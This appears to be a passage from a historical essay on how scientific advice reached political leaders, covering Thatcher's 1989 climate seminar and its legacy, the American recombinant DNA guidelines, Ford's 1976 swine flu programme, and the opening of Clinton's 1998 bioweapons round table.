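Thatcher summoned her cabinet to an all-day seminar at 10 Downing Street seven months after the speech. Tom Wigley, of the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, presented the science. Ken Currie, head of the government's Energy Technology Support Unit, covered ways of cutting emissions, and Tickell covered international agreements. Other guests from universities, research institutes and industry included James Lovelock, the independent scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis.

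*Global Climate Seminar*, a planning minute by Thatcher's official Dominic Morris (2016) that the government released 27 years later, gave one aim of the seminar as "refining the scientific consensus in this country". That is not quite the same as asking whether to act. The catalogue entry for the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *No.10 record of conversation ("Global Climate Seminar")* (2016) quotes two phrases from the 34-page official record, that warming was "likely" and that it was "essential to tackle this problem".

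The Herald reported the next day that ministers favoured nuclear power above all, followed by energy conservation and substitute fuels, including renewables. It put the expected warming by the second half of the twenty-first century at 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range as Charney's. Ministers planned to win over a nervous public by contrasting the dangers of warming with the "negligible" risks of nuclear power. David Cope, who ran a centre for environmental economics, said he had arrived sceptical of Thatcher's commitment and left convinced.

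Two days after the seminar, Thatcher's office asked the environment department for further proposals to keep up momentum, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's list of the papers on file, *Environmental Affairs* (2016). But Thatcher did not want the evidence made public. When an MP asked in May for the agenda and guest list, she gave only a general description. In November the Labour MP Frank Dobson asked her to publish the papers and name the experts, and her full answer was "No" (Hansard, 1989). The government did not release the file until December 2016, so until then outsiders could not compare what the experts had told ministers with what ministers did.

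The main diplomatic decision of that spring came before the seminar. The UK Cabinet's *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1989) for 11 May shows that a meeting chaired by Thatcher on 19 April had decided that Britain should promote an international agreement on climate change. It would start with a framework convention containing general principles, and detailed protocols would follow as the science matured. Ministers copied this design from the ozone treaties. They also wanted an alternative to France's much more ambitious proposals, which had just been presented at a conference in The Hague and which the minutes call "ill-conceived". Thatcher opposed creating a new international authority, and a framework convention did not require one.

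In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and in 1997 they added a protocol at Kyoto. Britain was an early promoter of this design, but several other governments and the UN's environment programme were also working towards a treaty. Thatcher's seminar can't have caused the British decision, because it took place a week later.

Fifteen days after the briefing, the same minutes show, ministers used the greenhouse effect to argue against an environmental rule. The European Commission wanted stricter limits on exhaust fumes from small cars, which manufacturers could meet only by fitting catalytic converters. Ministers objected that converters made cars burn more fuel and emit more carbon dioxide. Thatcher called it paradoxical to tighten the standards while worsening the greenhouse effect, and the cabinet agreed to resist the interim rules. Ministers also worried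 about prices and British car makers, so the greenhouse effect was probably a convenient extra argument.

### What became of Currie's eight options

Two of the people who drafted Currie's paper later compared it with events, which makes it unusually easy to check. In *Thirty years of climate mitigation*, Lees and Eyre (2021) explain that their team assumed Britain would need to halve its 1988 carbon dioxide emissions by 2020, a goal based on the Toronto conference. If the economy grew at its usual rate, Britain would have to emit 477 million tonnes a year less than it otherwise would. The team listed eight ways to do this, whose savings partly overlapped.

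| Option | Possible saving by 2020, as estimated in 1989 (million tonnes of CO2 a year) | Actual saving by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 191 | 224 |
| Nuclear power | 110 | 0 |
| Cleaner fossil fuel generation | 71 | 66 |
| Transport fuel switching | 55 | 6 |
| Renewable electricity | 33 | 69 |
| Heat and power from waste | 29 | 27 |
| Reforestation | 11 | 10 |
| Carbon capture | 10 | 0 |

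Emissions in 2019 were about 40% below their 1988 level, so Britain came fairly close, but by a route nobody in the room had planned. The nuclear figure assumed 24 new reactors, and Britain completed one, which only helped replace older ones. In November 1989, one day after Thatcher spoke about climate at the United Nations, her government dropped the plans for further reactors because private investors would not carry the costs. The team had largely ruled out gas because a European directive restricted its use in power stations. Europe repealed the directive in 1991, and the newly privatised electricity companies built gas plants because they were cheap. Most of the efficiency gains came after 2005, driven by British and European regulations. Energy use also fell partly because factories moved abroad.

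The seminar gave ministers a sound list of options, but other people carried them out later for other reasons. Even the government's target fell far short of the paper's assumption. In May 1990 Thatcher offered to bring emissions back to their 1990 level by 2005, provided other countries did their part.

Thatcher's critics have long argued that she took up climate change to help the nuclear industry. The Ecologist's *How Margaret Thatcher came to sound the climate alarm* describes the debate, and The Herald's report fits the critics' theory. But her interest continued after the reactor programme collapsed, which suggests that nuclear power was at most part of her motive.

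### Houghton's presentation and the Hadley Centre

In May 1990 Thatcher invited John Houghton to present the findings of the IPCC working group on physical science to her cabinet. Houghton chaired the group and was head of the Meteorological Office, Britain's weather service. A 2004 account by Chris Folland and colleagues, which appears in All Our Yesterdays' *May 21, 1990* (2026), gives the date as 21 May. That was a Monday, and the cabinet normally met on Thursdays, so either it was a special session or the date is slightly wrong.

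On 25 May Thatcher gave the government's response to Houghton's report when she opened the Hadley Centre for Climate Prediction and Research at the Meteorological Office. She had announced the centre in her UN speech the previous November, before the cabinet presentation, so the presentation cannot explain it. The seminar is a more likely influence, since it took place six months before the announcement. But the Meteorological Office was already an established centre of climate modelling, and the new programme added about £6 million a year to that work, according to Hansard (1990). The plan probably owed something both to the seminar and to Houghton's position as head of the office that would run the centre.

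The Hadley Centre passes the tests of durability. It moved with the Meteorological Office to Exeter in 2003, has worked under every government since Thatcher's, and has supplied model results to successive IPCC reports. Like Carter's programme, it paid for research and imposed costs on nobody. It probably lasted longer because it belonged to a weather service that no government could do without, while Carter's programme belonged to a department that the next president wanted to shrink. Thatcher's successor, John Major, was also from her own party. Jill Rutter, who advised him, told DeSmog's *Confidential Archive Documents Reveal UK Government's Efforts to Cement Image* that climate was probably not his top priority but "felt like an important Thatcher legacy". Major left it to ministers and to activist officials in the environment department.

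Thatcher later changed her mind. In her book *Statecraft* (2002) she attacked climate campaigners as alarmists, called the issue an excuse for supranational socialism, and praised George W. Bush for rejecting the Kyoto Protocol. By then her change of mind made no difference to the Hadley Centre or the convention.

### The Climate Change Act 2008

Britain's strongest climate policy came 19 years after the seminar, under a different party. Its long-term target began with the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing advisory body, which recommended in 2000 that Britain cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050. The government adopted that target in 2003, and a stricter version had become law by the time a later government abolished the Royal Commission in 2011.

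Competition between the parties explains the passage of Britain's Climate Change Act in 2008 better than any briefing does. Tony Blair's chief scientific adviser, David King, pressed him hard on climate, and this may have helped, but the idea of a binding law came from a campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. More than 400 MPs signed a motion supporting it. David Cameron, who wanted to modernise the Conservatives' image, then called for a climate bill, and the Labour government did not want to look less green than the opposition. Only a handful of MPs voted against the act.

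The act set a legally binding target for cutting emissions by 2050, which Parliament raised from 60% to 80% before passing the bill and to net zero in 2019. Governments must also set five-year limits on emissions, known as carbon budgets, about twelve years ahead. A statutory Climate Change Committee advises on each budget and reports on progress every year. In effect, its published advice replaced occasional briefings, and ministers must respond to it and explain any decision to set a different budget from the one it recommends.

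The Climate Change Act still works. In 2025 the Climate Change Committee advised cutting emissions to 87% below 1990 levels by 2040 (Carbon Brief, *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’*, 2025), and in June 2026 MPs approved the new carbon budget by a comfortable majority. The Conservatives and Reform UK, a right-wing party that campaigns against net zero, opposed it (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026), so the cross-party agreement that produced the act has gone. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the act if her party wins a majority, a pledge that Ward criticised in detail (*Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, 2025). The Labour government that took office under Andy Burnham in July 2026 has kept the act, but in its first budget, in October, it announced a "new course on energy" focused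 on low bills (Carbon Brief, *UK budget 2026*, 2026).

The act has already passed the ten-year test, but Parliament could repeal it with one ordinary vote in each house, so its survival now depends mostly on the next general election.

### The IPCC and the American withdrawal

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. The United States pushed for a body that answered to governments because, according to All Our Yesterdays, American officials thought scientists had rushed politicians into action on ozone and did not want that to happen again. The new panel displaced an independent group of scientists that had already begun to advise on greenhouse gases. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but its nearly 200 member governments approve the summaries line by line and make decisions by consensus.

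Government control has made the panel slower and its wording more cautious, but it has also made the findings hard for governments to disown, since their own delegates agreed to them. The panel has finished six rounds of assessment, and its first report contributed directly to the 1992 convention. No single leader created the panel, which probably helped it survive changes of government in its member countries.

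Consensus also lets a few members block the panel's decisions. In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish the next set of reports. Many want all three main reports ready for the 2028 "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want some of them to come later. Opponents of the faster schedule argue that it would rush the authors and politicise the science. The meeting also ended without a budget, which left the panel in a "serious funding crisis" (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Report authors protested in an open letter. In early December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but still no timetable (Basu, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026).

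In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the government to withdraw from the IPCC, which the United States had done more than any other country to shape, and from the UN climate convention and dozens of other international bodies. American scientists still take part as IPCC authors, many of them nominated by a group of universities instead of the government. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January, and its exit from the convention takes effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). George H. W. Bush signed the convention in 1992 and the Senate approved it without a recorded vote, so it had the strongest legal form an American president can give an international promise. The American commitment will have lasted about 35 years when the exit takes effect.

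A later president could rejoin the Paris Agreement with a letter and thirty days' notice, as Joe Biden did in 2021. But only members of the UN climate convention can belong to the agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would need a new Senate vote.

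## Recombinant DNA: lasting rules with little direct briefing of leaders

The American rules on recombinant DNA turned fifty in June 2026, although Congress never passed a statute to back them. They have already lasted longer than the country's membership of the UN climate convention will. Scientists warned each other about the new danger, then warned the agency that paid for their research. The president became involved only after the rules existed, and the White House file on his decision contains no briefing by a scientist. People often list the case beside ozone and climate as one in which scientists warned a leader.

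### Gene splicing and the 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1972 biologists in California found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut the same way. A researcher could then splice a foreign gene into a small ring of bacterial DNA, put the ring into the bacterium E. coli, and let the bacteria copy it. Because E. coli also lives in the human gut, some biologists feared that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory carrying genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or genes from a virus that causes tumours.

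Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first to face the question in practice. He planned to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his group also meant to put the hybrid into E. coli. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, and that autumn Berg postponed the E. coli part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces what followed. Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, a few months after the Asilomar conference.

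In June 1973, biologists at a research conference in New Hampshire heard a talk on EcoRI and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee publicly asked scientists everywhere in July 1974 to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The committee also urged caution in splicing animal DNA into bacteria, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

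### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. The list of participants includes officials from the NIH and other research agencies, but no elected politicians or White House staff.

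The conference replaced the pause with containment, which was stricter for experiments judged riskier. Containment was both physical, using special laboratories, and biological, using crippled bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. The British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted the biological approach. The organisers wrote the final statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it on the last morning. The next day, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

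The committee then spent most of a year drafting permanent guidelines, and Fredrickson presented the draft at a public meeting whose panel included lawyers, ethicists and consumer representatives. He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned some experiments, prohibited the release of recombinant organisms into the environment, and sorted the remaining experiments into four levels of containment. A level-four laboratory needed airlocks and protective clothing.

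According to NIH (1976), the guidelines applied to its own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors. The federal government funded most of this research in the 1970s, so a university that broke the rules risked losing much of its support. The NIH could attach these conditions to its grants without going to Congress. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, describes the main test of this sanction in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation. Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing NIH grants and his chances of winning new ones for three years.

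The sanction did not apply to companies that took no federal money. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that most of industry complied voluntarily. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports instead that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the rules. Johnson's version is more likely, since government lawyers concluded in early 1977 that no existing law clearly covered all such work.

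### What reached President Ford

On 22 July 1976, a month after the guidelines came out, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Gerald Ford. They congratulated the administration but worried that the rules covered only federally funded research. Kennedy sent Fredrickson a copy the same day.

Ford took two months to answer. On 18 September an aide, James Cannon, sent him a short memo, with replies to the senators and an order to government departments ready to sign. *Guidelines for Conducting Genetic Research* (Connor, 1976), a cover note from another aide, records that Ford reviewed the memo and signed the papers. Cannon's memo describes the guidelines and the senators' concern but gives no evidence about the risk and does not mention E. coli or tumour viruses. The papers Ford signed supported a committee of all the agencies involved, as the health secretary, David Mathews,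 had proposed. In *Memorandum for the Heads of Departments and Agencies* (Ford, 1976), the president cites only Mathews's advice.

The National Library of Medicine credits Fredrickson with persuading Ford to set up the committee, and the idea may well have been his. But it reached Ford through a cabinet secretary and an aide, as a routine paper for signature. This was not a scientific briefing in the strict sense, and it came too late to have produced the guidelines.

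Ford's signature did help to spread the NIH guidelines. Fredrickson chaired the new committee, and in November 1976 every federal research agency endorsed them. The committee then asked whether the government could impose them on private laboratories too. It examined four laws, on workplace safety, toxic substances, the transport of hazardous materials and communicable disease, and found that each left gaps or invited a legal challenge. In March 1977, with Jimmy Carter now president, it recommended a new statute under which the government would license laboratories, register projects and override most state and local rules. Fredrickson explained the plan to Congress that month, in testimony printed in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977).

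### Why Congress passed nothing

Cook-Deegan writes in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, that in March 1977 most people involved thought a law on recombinant DNA was inevitable and argued only about its contents. He counts sixteen bills over several years. Kennedy's Senate bill and a House bill cleared their committees, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber in the Congress of 1977 and 1978.

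The evidence changed while Congress was debating. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists concluded that K-12, the weakened strain of E. coli used in most laboratories, was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, a newspaper report from that year, describes scientists who had raised the alarm and were now working to head off the strictest parts of Kennedy's bill. In June, 137 people at the same New Hampshire conference that had started the process in 1973 signed a letter to Congress against the bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

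Supporters of a law also disagreed with each other. After Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium, universities wanted a federal law that would stop cities from setting stricter rules, while environmental groups wanted cities to keep that power. Harvard lobbied for the override, then withdrew its support when an amendment weakened it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Zimmerman, a House aide, puts more weight on procedure in his memo *The Recombinant DNA Act*. He wrote that everyone agreed on the NIH guidelines as the safety standard, but that the bills contained so much administrative detail that amendments overwhelmed them.

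Zimmerman proposed a two-year interim law that would have extended the guidelines to everyone, with inspections and fines of $5,000. Fredrickson endorsed it. Two House committees approved the bill in the spring of 1978, but it went no further. By then Congress had less reason to act, because the guidelines already covered most of the research and the feared accidents had not happened.

### Britain

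British scientists started at the same time, and Britain had a statutory system within four years. A working party under Lord Ashby, set up soon after Berg's letter, reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. It wanted research to continue under a code of practice and a central advisory service, but thought statutory control would be unreasonably difficult. The government was less sure, and in August it asked a second working party, under the public health scientist Robert Williams, to draft the code and look again at legal controls (Hansard, 1975).

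Williams recommended that laboratories do this work only with the knowledge and agreement of a central advisory group, according to Hansard (1976). The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group started work at the end of that year. In 1978 the government required laboratories to notify the authorities of such work, using regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Ministers therefore did not need a new bill, and the rules covered companies as well as universities. The scientific advice in the United States was similar, but British ministers already had a statute broad enough to use, which probably explains much of the difference between the two countries.

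Britain is not a better example of a briefing to a head of government, because the education department handled the subject in Parliament throughout. The advisory group lasted about seven years. In January 1984 a minister announced that the hazards, though real, were smaller than people had feared, and that a new committee under the Health and Safety Commission would take over (Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*). The legal duties remained, and Britain still regulates contained work with genetically modified organisms under health and safety law.

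### Loosening and replacing the American rules

The first NIH guidelines had no procedure for changing them, a serious flaw that a revision at the end of 1978 fixed. Anyone could propose a change, which had to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a public meeting of the committee. The NIH director then made the decision. The revision also added more non-scientists to the committee. Like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule, the procedure let officials change the controls without going back to legislators.

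Officials mostly used it to relax the rules. The NIH reduced containment for many K-12 experiments in January 1980 and exempted most of them in July 1981. These changes mattered because about 80% of studies used that strain. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, proposed with a colleague to make the guidelines voluntary. The committee refused, voting 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

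The committee then turned to reviewing gene therapy, the use of recombinant DNA to treat patients. When the NIH proposed abolishing the committee in 1996, scientific societies and others objected. The NIH kept it but left the approval of trials to the FDA. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's remaining review of individual trials and replaced it with a panel that advises on emerging technologies. The committee had lasted more than forty years, but by then the guidelines did not depend on it, because biosafety committees at each university or company applied them day to day.

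The guidelines are still in force in December 2026, though probably not for much longer. In April 2024 the NIH added rules for gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. In March 2025 it told institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, starting with meetings held that June. In September it announced an overhaul of the guidelines (NIH, 2025), and on 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace them. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a notice to researchers, the draft would cover a broader range of biohazards than recombinant DNA. Comments closed on 19 October, and the NIH has not issued a final version.

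On 28 July 2026 the White House separately released a policy restricting "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning certain experiments that could make germs more harmful, along with some research abroad. It replaces earlier controls built around a list of pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The policy is based only on an executive order.

### Did scientists regulate themselves to keep legislators out?

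Some critics think the arrangement was a way to avoid real regulation. At Asilomar, a group called Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Kennedy complained that the scientists there "were making public policy" and "making it in private", as quoted in *Germ Line Gene Editing*. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH would be regulating the research it paid for. *Pathogen Security*, a 2015 article on biosecurity, praises the episode as a precedent for self-governance, but it can also support the critics' charge, since it concludes, "By being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation."

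The dates don't fit the idea that the first warnings were meant to keep politicians away. Berg postponed his experiment in 1971 and asked for the moratorium in 1974, before Congress had shown much interest. If that was the aim, it failed, since Kennedy held his first hearing two months after Asilomar. But fear of outside control did affect the conference. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the liability and the federal agencies that scientists might face, and Fredrickson wrote that this made them more determined to finish with an agreement.

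The charge is much stronger for 1977 and 1978, when researchers and universities lobbied against bills they disliked. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, campaigned against any legislation (*Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). Fredrickson's record is mixed. He preferred guidelines to law because they were easier to revise, but he chaired the committee that recommended a statute and backed the interim bill.

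Walters defends the results, noting that the committee met in public, published its papers, included lay members and penalised Cline. He estimates that the precautions delayed research by two or three years at most. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) also treats the first guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. This defence is fair but limited, because the system had an easy test. The danger turned out to be small, and the committee's main job was to relax rules that NIH grantees found burdensome. Nobody knows whether the NIH would have tightened the rules as readily.

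Compliance was also imperfect. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using bacterial DNA that the NIH director had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with approved material, then announced their success in May without mentioning the breach.

The grant condition has weakened as well. Federal spending on health research roughly doubled between 1986 and 1995, from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry spending tripled, from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion, according to NIH figures that Walters cites. A rule that works through federal grants has the most force when the government pays for most of the research, as it did in 1976.

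## Pandemics and biological attack: presidential briefings from 1976 to 2026

President Ford signed the recombinant DNA papers of September 1976 without hearing from a scientist, but six months earlier he had spent an afternoon in the Cabinet Room with a group of scientists who were advising him on swine flu. He followed their recommendation the same day, and the resulting programme ended within a year. Bill Clinton's meeting with scientists in 1998 seems to have changed his mind much less, but the medical stockpile he proposed six weeks later still exists.

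### How a memo on swine flu reached Ford

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with flu. One left his sickbed for a five-mile night march, collapsed and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that he and three others had caught a swine flu virus. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to the swine flu virus. Blood tests later suggested that at least 200 recruits, and perhaps 500, had been infected, but searches outside the camp found no sign that the virus was spreading from person to person.

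The best account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair*, a 1978 study that the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, both at Harvard, wrote for the next administration's health secretary. They reconstructed the decision from files and interviews with most of the people involved.

On 10 March David Sencer, the director of the CDC, met with his outside advisers on vaccines. Most of them later said they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of preparing to vaccinate everyone, but he got no answer.

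The government had about two weeks to order a new vaccine, because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised them. It had months to decide whether to inject anyone with it. Sencer combined the two decisions in a memo dated 13 March. He called a pandemic a "strong possibility", described the choice as "go or no go", and proposed vaccinating 213 million people in three months for $134 million. He also warned that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

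The risk sounded worse at each step up to the president. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that there would be a major epidemic in the autumn and that projections showed a million American deaths. The advisers' private odds implied a much lower risk. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and the chance that it would be as deadly as the one in 1918 was also 2%, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was 1 in 2,500. At 20% for each, it was 1 in 25.

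### The meetings of 22 and 24 March

On 22 March, the day before he lost a primary to Ronald Reagan, Ford reviewed the proposal with Mathews, Theodore Cooper (the assistant secretary for health) and White House aides. Several aides told him that the programme was a political trap, since he would look foolish if no pandemic came and incompetent if one did. One of them recalled thinking that the White House could not reject Sencer's memo because somebody would leak it: "That memo's a gun to our head." Nobody warned Ford about serious side effects, the difficulty of setting doses for children, or the manufacturers' liability insurance.

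Ford was inclined to go ahead. But Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, wanted outside scientists to commit themselves in public, and Ford wanted to know whether any of them disagreed. The post of science adviser was vacant, so Ford put off the decision for two days and asked his staff to bring in experts.

James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, drew up the list with Cooper, who consulted Sencer and others. Sencer therefore helped choose the people who would judge his own memo. They invited Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines and disliked each other. Sabin had already signalled support, and Cavanaugh reasoned that Salk would find any weakness in the plan. Alexander was not invited, because Cavanaugh had never heard of him and nobody else suggested him.

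After polling his advisers by telephone, Sencer had also told Washington that they were unanimous. One of them remembered hearing that Congress would accept only an all-out programme. Another remembered hearing that the White House was insisting on mass vaccination and thought he was following its lead, although officials there believed they were acting on the experts' advice.

The chapter *Ford Announces* in Neustadt and Fineberg's study describes the session of 24 March. Sencer opened with a briefing. Salk strongly urged mass vaccination, Sabin agreed, and Ford asked the others around the table for their views. He then called for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and everyone raised a hand. When he asked for objections, there was a long silence. He offered to hear doubts in private and waited a few minutes in the Oval Office. One of the experts later regretted not telling him that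 the country should wait until it was sure the threat was real.

Ford seems to have asked for objections sincerely, but the way he asked made dissent hard. Everyone had already voted in front of him and their colleagues, so an objector would have had to reverse his own vote. Many also thought the meeting was staged. They were partly right, since Sencer had telephoned one of them the night before to tell him when to speak and what Ford would ask. A private vote, or a request for each person's estimate of the odds, might have revealed the disagreement.

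Ford took the unanimity as a reason to act at once. He walked to the press room with Salk and Sabin and announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". That evening CBS News reported that some doctors and officials thought the plan premature but were afraid to say so. With a few telephone calls, its reporter had found dissent that Ford had failed to find in a formal meeting. The sources included experts inside the CDC, one of whom called the plan "a crazy program".

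The swine flu decision is one of the clearest cases of scientific advice causing a president to act. The selection problem is small, because nothing suggests that Ford cared about influenza before March. Other explanations are also weak, since only one person had died, no court had set a deadline, and Ford's political advisers saw little to gain. Neustadt and Fineberg also rejected the suspicion, common at the time, that the programme was motivated by election politics.

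### Forty million vaccinations and no pandemic

Congress approved the money by large majorities, and Ford signed the bill on 15 April. Problems that nobody had raised with him then appeared. In June one manufacturer turned out to have made two million doses from the wrong virus. The first trials found no acceptable dose for children. Later trials found one in October, but by then there was only enough of the right vaccine for about 4 million of the 57 million people aged 3 to 18. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine from 1 July, and the manufacturers would not supply it without protection from lawsuits. A CDC official had warned the health department about vaccine liability on 5 January, before anyone at Fort Dix fell ill.

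Congress settled the insurance dispute in August, during a scare over an unexplained illness among war veterans in Philadelphia that proved not to be flu. Under the new law, people who believed the vaccine had injured them would bring their claims against the government.

Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic. Nine states suspended their programmes, although investigators found no link to the vaccine. Ford, who lost the election three weeks later, was vaccinated on television to reassure the public.

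In late November health officials in Minnesota told the CDC about a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and sometimes death. By 14 December, according to Neustadt and Fineberg's chronology, the CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in recently vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme two days later and never resumed it on a mass scale.

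Health workers had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death from the side effect at about one in two million, which implies around twenty deaths. In a severe pandemic, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed those deaths. But no pandemic came, so the vaccine prevented almost no illness.

The programme fails the tests of durability, although parts of it were useful. The CDC had built a better system for detecting side effects, and in 1978 the Carter administration asked Congress for a permanent programme of flu vaccination for people at high risk. That was close to the modest option Sencer had listed in his memo and rejected.

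### What went wrong, and Sencer's defence

Neustadt and Fineberg named seven failings. Among them, specialists were too confident in theories based on very few pandemics, and health officials were eager to make their lay superiors do the right thing. The most important was probably what they called "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided". They thought the government could have ordered the vaccine in March and announced a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

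They also wanted officials to answer Alexander's question before starting any such programme: what evidence, and by when, would make them change course, and what would they do instead? In July the CDC checked reports of swine flu from Manila, Taiwan and elsewhere and found them all false. But nobody had said in March how a summer without cases should affect the programme, so Ford had no agreed reason to reconsider. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible, but that would have been true in any year.

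Their other main remedy was to ask experts for probabilities. If two specialists give different numbers, their disagreement is visible and each has to explain it. Cooper and Sencer were proud of having refused to give probabilities. Many doctors thought it unprofessional to put a figure on a judgement that no laboratory test could confirm, especially in front of laymen.

Sencer lost his job in February 1977. Nearly thirty years later, in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, he defended the decision to vaccinate and argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. But he regretted the large White House meeting and the president's press conference because they made a public health measure look political. He thought a small group should have discussed the evidence and scientists should have explained it to the public.

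His memory was not always reliable. He recalled that the CDC had deliberately played down 1918, but the second fact in his memo was that the virus was related to the one that killed 450,000 Americans in that pandemic. His argument about speed is stronger. A flu shot takes about two weeks to work, and the 1976 programme reached roughly four million people a week, so vaccinating everyone would have taken a year. Sceptical state officials claimed that they could have planned and finished the job in two months if the virus had returned, but that was never tested. Waiting would therefore have been risky, though the government could have reduced the risk by preparing clinics in advance.

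The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, found similar problems in Britain. Its first report, in July 2024, concluded that before the pandemic ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough, while advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and often fell into groupthink. Its second, in November 2025, covered decisions made during the pandemic. It praised the government's scientific advisory group for the quality and speed of its work, but found that ministers had not given the group clear objectives. It criticised Boris Johnson, then prime minister, for failing to treat the virus as an emergency in February 2020. It also found that worry about "behavioural fatigue", in which people would soon tire of restrictions, had no basis in behavioural science. The inquiry cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week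 earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Johnson had far more contact with scientists than Ford did, so access to scientists alone does not explain the difference between good and bad decisions.

### Clinton's round table of 10 April 1998

Clinton was worried about biological weapons long before he met the experts. In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), he traced his concern to the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and the size of the old Soviet weapons programme. He also mentioned *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 thriller by Richard Preston about an engineered virus in New York. Clinton had already issued a directive on disease surveillance in 1996, according to a book from the reference publisher ABC-CLIO, so popular accounts such as the Heritage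 Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent* oversimplify when they give the novel most of the credit.

According to Wright's (2007) critical history of American bioterrorism policy, Clinton heard about Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* from Craig Venter, a gene-sequencing entrepreneur, at a private gathering in December 1997, and then asked officials to read it. In March 1998 Richard Clarke, who ran counterterrorism policy at the White House, held a secret exercise for about forty senior officials in which an invented virus spread across California. The officials did not know how to respond, and Clarke wanted them to be frightened enough to ask for money.

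The round table followed a few weeks later. Frank Young, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, moderated it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998), the record of a photograph that Clinton signed. The White House's *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (1998) lists the other outside experts:

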